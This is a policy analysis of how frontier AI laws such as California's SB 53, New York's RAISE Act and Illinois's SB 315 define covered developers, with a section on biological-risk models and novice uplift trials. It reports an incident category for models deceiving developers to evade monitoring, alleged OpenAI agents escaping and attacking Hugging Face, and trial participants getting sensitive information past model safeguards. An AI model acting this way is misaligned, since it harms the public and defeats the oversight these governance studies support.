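Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that their trigger could cover far too few developers. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders would not address most of the danger. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how governments should regulate those models.

They think a separate company-based law could cover smaller firms making dangerous models if there were only a manageable number of them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. Strict controls on possessing or using powerful models, in their view, would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier AI for defence. They argue that the leading companies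 would still need their own rules because the most advanced systems would continue to create new risks.

Evidence from 2026 makes the concession more important. Lawfare reports that models from several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, are at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. On OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models, the share of traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is only part of the market, and some Chinese developers belong to very large companies that might exceed a spending threshold. But low development costs make it more likely that a capable model will come from a developer below the threshold.

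The person who makes a model dangerous may not be a developer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that combines many of a model's own attempts at an answer. With it, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The result shows that someone can get much more out of a downloaded model by spending money on running it, which a trigger based on research spending would not count. It does not show that the small model could help with a weapon.

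### Replies from 2026

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the most direct reply to the Carnegie paper. They agree that rules focused on models are becoming less effective as more capability comes from better tools and longer reasoning. They think company-level rules can help, for example by requiring extra review before a developer gives a model much more time to reason. They call these rules a "foundational layer" that needs other layers on top of it.

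They identify three weaknesses. Company rules are hard to apply to open-weight models and decentralised development, where no single organisation is responsible for the result. Licensing requirements may favour established companies over new competitors. Companies may also comply on paper without becoming safer.

The concern about competition applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger than to licensing, since a high spending threshold exempts new entrants until they become large. They offer no comparable answer to the concern that companies will comply only on paper. Outside audits might help, and both men co-wrote the January 2026 audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, although co-authorship did not imply agreement with every claim in it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could also become a checkbox exercise, particularly if companies choose and pay their own auditors.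 They suggest a separate body to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work.

The audit proposal would scrutinise whole companies, but it defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. To catch specialised systems that score poorly on general tests, Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, and meeting any one of them would bring a system within the definition. A small developer with one dangerous model could then be audited, but someone would first have to measure what the model could do, a step the Carnegie proposal was designed to avoid.

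Goemans and colleagues would extend responsibility to companies that build on other developers' models. For instance, the maker of a coding assistant much more capable than its underlying model could evaluate the finished product and add its own safeguards. Regulators would have to find such companies among a very large number of ordinary software firms. Cloud providers might also watch for unusual patterns of computing use, but Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether misuse would require enough computing to stand out.

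Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, Hadfield wants the government to be informed, but proposes registering frontier models. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and the government could suspend the registration if it learned of a serious danger. Because customers do the checking, this system could reach foreign developers whose accounts a US regulator would struggle to inspect. It would again require defining which models must be registered, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it downloads and uses only internally.

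None of these replies fully addresses the case of a small developer that releases an open-weight model without knowing that it can help someone make a weapon. A spending trigger would not require that developer to test the model, and a registry that required only existing test results might receive none. Once people had downloaded the model, neither imposing a duty on the company nor suspending its registration would remove their copies.

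## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 to 2026

California's SB 53 imposes duties on developers whose training compute is above a threshold, and more duties on those among them with higher revenue. Governor Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws with nearly the same definitions.

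### A compute threshold followed by a revenue test

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Operations it still intends to perform count too, so a developer planning a run of 3×10^26 operations has duties from the start of training. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that are under common control with it.

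The Carnegie Endowment describes the aim as covering the largest developers and the most dangerous models while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems. But the revenue does not have to come from AI. A small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold, while an independent laboratory with an identical model and no sales would not, even if investors had given it billions. The test also lags behind a company's growth. A company whose revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028, and it could release several frontier models before then.

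The two tiers have different duties:

| SB 53 provision | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
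| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts include a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not its dangerous abilities. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore comply with the law while releasing a frontier model without checking whether it helps people make pathogens, though the company could not lie about the risk.

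The lower tier's duties are also hard to enforce. The penalty section, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), names only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing that penalty. But safety employees can sue a developer of either size that retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic risk, and they can seek an injunction and recover legal fees. This protection also covers dangers from foundation models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but only for staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

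### Internal use and incident reports

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and they are confidential and exempt from public records requests. This duty covers models that are never released to customers, which the EU's market-based definition largely leaves out.

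Developers of both sizes have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the text in AGORA, four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
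- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the first three require actual harm. The fourth requires a judgement about both deception and risk. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on these incidents without naming the companies.

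### The developer's own capability thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to test their models' capabilities, but it does not use the results to decide who has duties. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the developer responds to those assessments, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

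A company's framework might commit it to restricting access and strengthening security if a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The company chooses that threshold, but the state can penalise it for failing to follow its own framework. Compute and revenue determine which companies the law covers, and those companies write the capability-based triggers for their own models.

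This avoids the problem that made the definition in the 2023 executive order fail, because lawmakers do not have to agree on a test for "substantial" help. It also lets two companies set very different limits and both comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing just before the bill passed, says the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

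Making the promises binding also gives a company a reason to promise less, because a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to a named test and a fixed limit. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a commitment.

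### What lawmakers removed from SB 53

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Bennett (2025) wrote about that version in *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* in July 2025, shortly before Senator Wiener added the transparency rules. Legislators then narrowed the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying, and the Assembly committee lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

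Legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have needed a full safety framework under the earlier text, but now has only the lower tier's duties. Legislators also deleted a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

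The earlier bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law instead directs the Department of Technology to recommend changes, which the Legislature can adopt or ignore. The Attorney General could have acted faster, for example after a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, but would then have decided both which developers were covered and which to sue.

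Two less prominent amendments also mattered later. One limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and the other replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with the confidential summaries.

Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. Reason Foundation praises the law's narrow scope but thinks its definition of a frontier model needs improvement.

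### Three tests for a new definition

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must weigh three practical qualities of any definition.

**Early determination** is how well developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover them. **Simplicity** concerns how complicated that decision is. **Outside verifiability** is how well outsiders can check the answer.

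The revenue test does well on all three criteria. Once a company has closed the previous year's books, it knows its status for the whole calendar year, and an auditor can check the revenue figure. The compute test also does well on early determination, but it is less simple than it looks because SB 53 does not say how to treat synthetic data. Outsiders can verify a developer's total only with access to the computing records.

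A threshold based on measured capability would fail the first test, and would do poorly on simplicity unless the state named a standard evaluation. The department could still recommend one, because the law only requires it to take the tests into account. It could keep a compute threshold for security duties during training and use evaluation results to bring dangerous smaller models under the law later.

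None of the three tests concerns whether a definition covers the dangerous models. The law addresses coverage separately, by calling for definitions that fit models and developers "at the frontier" and large developers that are "well-resourced". That instruction would not obviously allow the department to extend the law to an older or cheaper model that had become dangerous. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. Maldonado argued in August 2026 that the legal definition should change as the technology does.

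The California Department of Technology invited comments from companies, academics, open-source developers and the public until June 1, 2026. It has not yet issued its first recommendations, which are due by January 1, 2027. The department must follow any definition in federal law or regulation to the extent that it fits SB 53's purposes, so Congress could influence those recommendations.

### New York: from spending to revenue

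New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The original text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute. The duties fell on "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

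The distillation clause was an unusually direct answer to a known weakness of compute thresholds. If a leading developer spent $8 million distilling its best model into a small one, the small model would have counted as a frontier model despite its low training compute. But a start-up that spent the same amount distilling another company's model would normally have had no duties, because it had not spent $100 million. The clause mainly prevented large developers from treating small models distilled from their own as exempt.

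The original act was stricter than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the original act prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also gave them 72 hours to report an incident and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments, which followed in March 2026, replaced most of the original with California's approach, including the revenue test. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and lowered the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

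The change from a spending test to a revenue test reclassified some companies. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on computing but sells nothing would have been a large developer under the original act, but falls in the lower tier under the revenue test. A large corporation's subsidiary that trained one model above 10^26 operations for $80 million was outside the original act, but counts as large once its parent's revenue is included. California's definition, which New York has largely adopted, has no distillation clause, so a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is generally not a frontier model, even if a large developer makes it.

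### Illinois and mandatory audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The one major difference is that Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit, a requirement that neither California nor New York kept in its final law.

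In California, the public can read a company's published framework and its reports about its tests, but usually cannot check whether the company did what it described. An outside auditor with access to internal records could check this. The value of the audit requirement will depend on the auditors' skill and independence, and on whether the small pool of specialists can meet the demand.

California has since been more cautious about audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, whose work a court may consider if someone later sues over harm from AI. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to join a public registry from 2029.

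OpenAI has endorsed the states' common framework as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in that trend. Matching definitions let a developer assess its status once and prepare much the same documents for each state. They also leave dangerous models below the compute threshold uncovered in all of them. Federal efforts to override state AI laws make this arrangement's future uncertain.

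### The first year of SB 53

Two reports from late 2026 defend the transparency approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices while the government gathers evidence and checks their claims. Among the contributors, Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, Ball to OpenAI and Michael Chen to the Office of Emergency Services.

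Singer and colleagues are less satisfied with the checking. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat which companies to cover as an open choice that will affect how the state manages risk for years.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The incident apparently fell outside the law's four categories because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and the deception category is narrow. An earlier draft that required actual harm in fewer cases might have covered it. The failure had little to do with whether developers or models trigger the law's duties, since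 SB 53 was written for companies like OpenAI and covers the development and internal use of frontier models as well as their release. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047.

A second weakness is that the 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore have longer to report an incident than one that notices it at once.

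In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and recommend further measures by November 16. The subjects include mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdown systems and broader incident reporting, according to Moses.

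### Allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. In February 2026, it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as reaching its "High" level for cybersecurity. The group said the framework required safeguards against the model pursuing the wrong goals, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

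The second accusation, in September, concerned the Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so. This claim is easier to check than the February dispute because it depends on whether OpenAI published the assessments, although the parties can still disagree about what the company promised.

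Both cases show the value and the limits of making a company's framework binding. Without SB 53, OpenAI would have broken at most a voluntary promise. But OpenAI wrote the framework and can offer its own interpretation of it, and only the Attorney General can ask a court to impose the penalty.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has yet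 ruled on these allegations.

The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. A claim under the unfair competition law can rest on a breach of another statute, which could include SB 53. The older laws allow the state to seek a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The older laws also apply to businesses in general, so the state does not have to show that OpenAI passed a compute or revenue threshold. But they work mainly after something has gone wrong, and they do not specify in advance which tests a developer must run or what it must report.

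California legislators proposed more AI bills on December 7, the first day of their new session. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the proposals include independent oversight of frontier developers. One of the bills, AB 1, is by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports AB 1 as a way to bring SB 53 closer to what he thinks it should have been.

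## Biological risk: specialised models and tests of general models, 2023 to 2026

Biological sequence models learn patterns in DNA, RNA or protein sequences, much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design proteins for new medicines, but some of these abilities could also help someone make a pathogen more harmful. Universities build most of the published models, at a cost far below the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. By contrast, the developers of general-purpose chatbots are easy to identify, but it is hard to measure how much a chatbot helps someone with little training in biology.

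### The threshold of 10^23 operations

The 2023 executive order required reports on any model trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold of 10^26. The order didn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that the biological models of the time used too little compute to reach the general threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covered nearly a hundred of them in early 2024, and none had reached 10^26 operations. One, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had taken about 6×10^23, and more than a dozen were within a factor of ten of the 10^23 threshold.

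A sequence model is trained on biological data, while much of a chatbot's training covers other subjects. The same number of training operations can therefore produce more biological ability in the sequence model, which is another reason to set its threshold lower.

Some developers do not publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a paper on efficient protein models, uses the standard approximation for transformers, the design behind most language models:

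training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token in these models is a small piece of a sequence. xTrimoPGLM-100B has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 6×10^23 operations, the same as Epoch's figure. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* describes EDEN, a newer family of models with up to 28 billion parameters, trained on 9.7 trillion tokens. The largest EDEN model probably took about 1.6×10^24 operations to train. The figure for ESM3-large below comes from Tech Policy Press, and the one for Evo 2 from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

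| Model | Training operations | Multiple of the 10^23 threshold | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 6×10^23 | 6 | 0.6% |
| ESM3-large (2024) | 10^24 | 10 | 1% |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.25×10^24 | 22.5 | 2.25% |
| EDEN, largest version | about 1.6×10^24 | about 16 | about 1.6% |

The biological threshold would have gone out of date more slowly than Epoch's first analysis suggested. That analysis found training compute growing eight- to tenfold a year, but a later update for Epoch by Villalobos and Atanasov found that growth was rapid between 2017 and 2021 and then slowed markedly. Evo 2 took less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which finished training about 20 months before Evo 2 appeared. At eightfold growth a year, Evo 2 would have taken about thirty times as much.

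The word "primarily" left a gap in the reporting requirement. As Epoch pointed out, a language model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in the main public databases without triggering either threshold. It would fall below the higher threshold, and the lower one would not apply because biology would make up only a minority of its data. Galactica-120B, a language model trained partly on biological databases, had already passed 10^23 operations but probably did not have to be reported, for the same reason.

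The threshold also had little to do with where the risk was. xTrimoPGLM-100B came from Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, both in China, where a US reporting duty is hard to enforce. Many useful models are far smaller. *ProtModernBERT* estimates that one small version of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, took at most about 10^21 operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold. Epoch AI later surveyed 1,196 biology models released since September 2024 and concluded that the supply and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. About a fifth of the surveyed models were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, most often ESM-2.

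If data is the main constraint, lawmakers could base the trigger on a model's training data. A rule might cover a model of any size trained on a defined set of dangerous viral data. Developers would know before training whether it applied to them, but the government would have to decide which data to list and keep the list up to date.

### Why laws on general-purpose models leave biology out

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither the state laws nor the EU's AI Act has a separate threshold for biological models. Evo 2 would have needed about 44 times as much training compute to count as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois.

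A company trigger would work no better, because a training run of 10^24 operations costs far less than the $1 billion in Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause. Epoch puts the cost in the high millions of dollars. At the lower prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, it would be about $700,000.

All four models in the table exceed the EU's threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, but the Commission's guidelines also require a model to generate language, images or video. Tech Policy Press suggests interpreting "language" to include protein sequences, since ESM3-large processes and generates them much as ChatGPT does English. Even if the Commission accepted this interpretation, ESM3-large would fall only in the lower tier, which does not require safety testing. Evo 2's training compute is less than a quarter of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The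 Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose.

It makes sense to leave most scientific models out of these laws, because requiring a university group to hire auditors for every model that predicts how a drug binds to a protein would cost a lot and prevent very little harm. The Johns Hopkins center thinks a very small number of current biological models pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems and deserve evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A law would therefore need a way to pick out those few without examining every model first.

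### Ranking tools by their potential for misuse

The Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced in 2025, is the most developed attempt to do this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the Index's researchers found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and selected 57 state-of-the-art ones for detailed assessment. They considered what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how available it was.

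RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. The researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have been more careful with the more dangerous tools.

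Safeguards are also rare in the wider field. Epoch found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models in its survey. Of all the models, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Epoch relied on published papers, so it would have missed undocumented precautions. But the gap between the two groups is too large for that to be the main explanation.

The safeguards used for chatbots often do not suit biological models. A chatbot can be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a sequence model receives a piece of DNA or protein, which does not reveal the user's purpose. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data instead. Evo 2's developers left out viruses known to infect humans, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers partly restored the missing ability with further training. Once a developer has released a model's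 weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw access.

Testing these models is difficult too. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that red-teaming could itself be dangerous, because testers might have to create new knowledge about biological weapons to find out whether a tool works. It recommends that governments regularly review the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities. RAND's planned observatory would automate part of this work and give developers a calculator for assessing their own tools.

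A government could use such an index as a capability-based trigger, for instance by requiring security and access controls for every tool rated Red. This would cover small developers whose tools were dangerous and place no new duties on most university groups. But reviewers can rate a tool only after somebody has published evidence about it, and by then people may have downloaded it. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation for RAND Europe, adds that development is spread across dozens of countries, and that many tools need too little computing power for export controls on chips to matter. Under the voluntary framework from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, developers would decide before release who should have access, based on the tool's risk and whether the user has a legitimate purpose.

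### The safeguard decisions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, including stronger security for the model's weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could no longer rule this out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decision was based partly on the company's own trials, in which the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons.

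OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could use a browser and other software to carry out tasks. It treated the system as "High" level for biology under its framework and added the safeguards for that level, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies applied a capability-based trigger without proof that their models had the capability. The definition in the 2023 order, by contrast, depended on abilities that a model had or could easily be given. If a law required safeguards whenever a developer could not rule out a specified danger, the duty would begin earlier, and developers would have a reason to pay for better tests to show that their models were safe. The law would also cover more models that are harmless. It would have to set how much evidence was enough, because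 no test can rule out a danger completely. In 2025, each company decided for itself how much was enough, and neither decision bound any other developer.

### Trials with novices

"Uplift" is the improvement in what people can do with AI compared with the tools they already have, usually an internet search. Chan and colleagues summarise two early trials from 2024. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a computer-based study covering a wider range of tasks and models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reports a trial in a real laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that a developer used to help decide whether to release a model.

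| Trial | Participants | Task and comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | Biological threat questions, GPT-4 against internet only | At most a mild improvement, not statistically significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Red teams | Attack plans, with and without a language model | No statistically significant difference in viability |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of computer-based tasks, several models against internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
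| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work, several models against internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | A small group of novices | A written laboratory plan, Beam against Kimi K3 | Not statistically significant |

Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who alternated between working with and without AI. They also recruited 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, most of whom did one long programming task. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Experts had also answered four of the sets of questions, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people with more practice could get more help from them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty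 getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

These results concern answering questions and solving problems on a computer, so they do not show whether a novice could do the physical work. The group without a technical background was also very small, and participants knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Hong and colleagues tested physical work directly. They randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 without the companies' safety filters. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together were a harmless stand-in for producing a virus. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and had no technical instruction. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the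 76 without it.

The AI group did somewhat better in other respects. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

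This trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models transformed novices' laboratory skills, but it cannot exclude a smaller effect that would still matter. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success with AI. It also did not test whether participants could set up a laboratory or obtain the materials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

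The two 2026 studies are consistent if AI currently helps more with knowledge than with skilled manual work, which is how Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence. Whether a law covers a model could therefore depend on the test it uses. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was also one of the models available in the laboratory trial, where it did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. A legal threshold based on expert-level answers would have covered o3, but one based on novices' laboratory success probably would not have.

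Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use examples of models' guidance to argue that models can already help motivated users develop biological weapons. Such examples can show that a model has dangerous knowledge, but not how often a novice would succeed in using it. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates, so their results may not predict well how a determined person with some training would perform. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university-level biology to benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

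It is also unclear how much uplift should trigger a duty. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and experienced forecasters, who predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. A legislature could use such an estimate to choose a limit, but forecasters' predictions for the original trial were far too high. They had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks.

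The Beam trial used a different baseline. Participants had five hours and could rely only on their assigned model, either Beam or Kimi K3. People could already use Kimi K3, so the comparison measured whether Beam would add to the existing risk. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small trial with a significant outlier. The choice of baseline would matter even more in a law. If the law compared each new model only with the best existing one, a series of small increases in helpfulness could all pass.

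Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after the trial began, and two of the companies had released new models before it ended. A rule that required a trial of this size before every release would delay models by months. Developers could instead run one every year or two and use quicker tests in between.

General models can also make specialised tools easier to use, because an AI agent can run biological software for a user who does not know how to operate it. A test of the chatbot alone may therefore underestimate what the user could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines the risks of this combination. Chan and colleagues recommend testing the agent together with its tools. A law that required large companies to test their agents this way would cover some of the danger from the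 small developers' tools those agents operate. It would not cover an open-weight agent from a developer who is not subject to the law.

### Controls at DNA synthesis

Someone who uses AI to design a dangerous sequence still has to turn it into physical DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from commercial companies, which can check the sequence and the customer. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point for this reason. The check works the same way whether the design came from Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook, and regardless of the developer's size or the model's training compute. It therefore covers designs made with models from small and foreign developers, which are the hardest to reach with rules on AI.

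The 2023 order treated DNA synthesis separately from the reports it required of AI developers, in a section that the think tank CSET has analysed. That section directed federal agencies to make screening of DNA orders a condition of research funding. The rule therefore depended on who funded a laboratory, which made it easy to enforce on grant holders but left out private buyers.

Companies have usually screened orders by comparing them with lists of known dangerous sequences, but AI tools can design proteins that work like known dangerous ones and have sequences different enough to escape detection. After researchers privately reported this weakness, updated screening software caught many more of these designs. Companies' standards also vary, and one company cannot see what a customer has ordered from another. Chan and colleagues recommend common definitions of dangerous sequences, screening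 based on what a sequence does, and ways for companies to share information about suspicious orders. The SecureDNA system can check an order without revealing the customer's sequence or the list of hazards.

Benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make DNA in-house, could weaken these controls because no outside company sees the order. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build tamper-resistant screening into the machines. This would put the duty on manufacturers, which regulators can identify, but it would not affect machines already in use.

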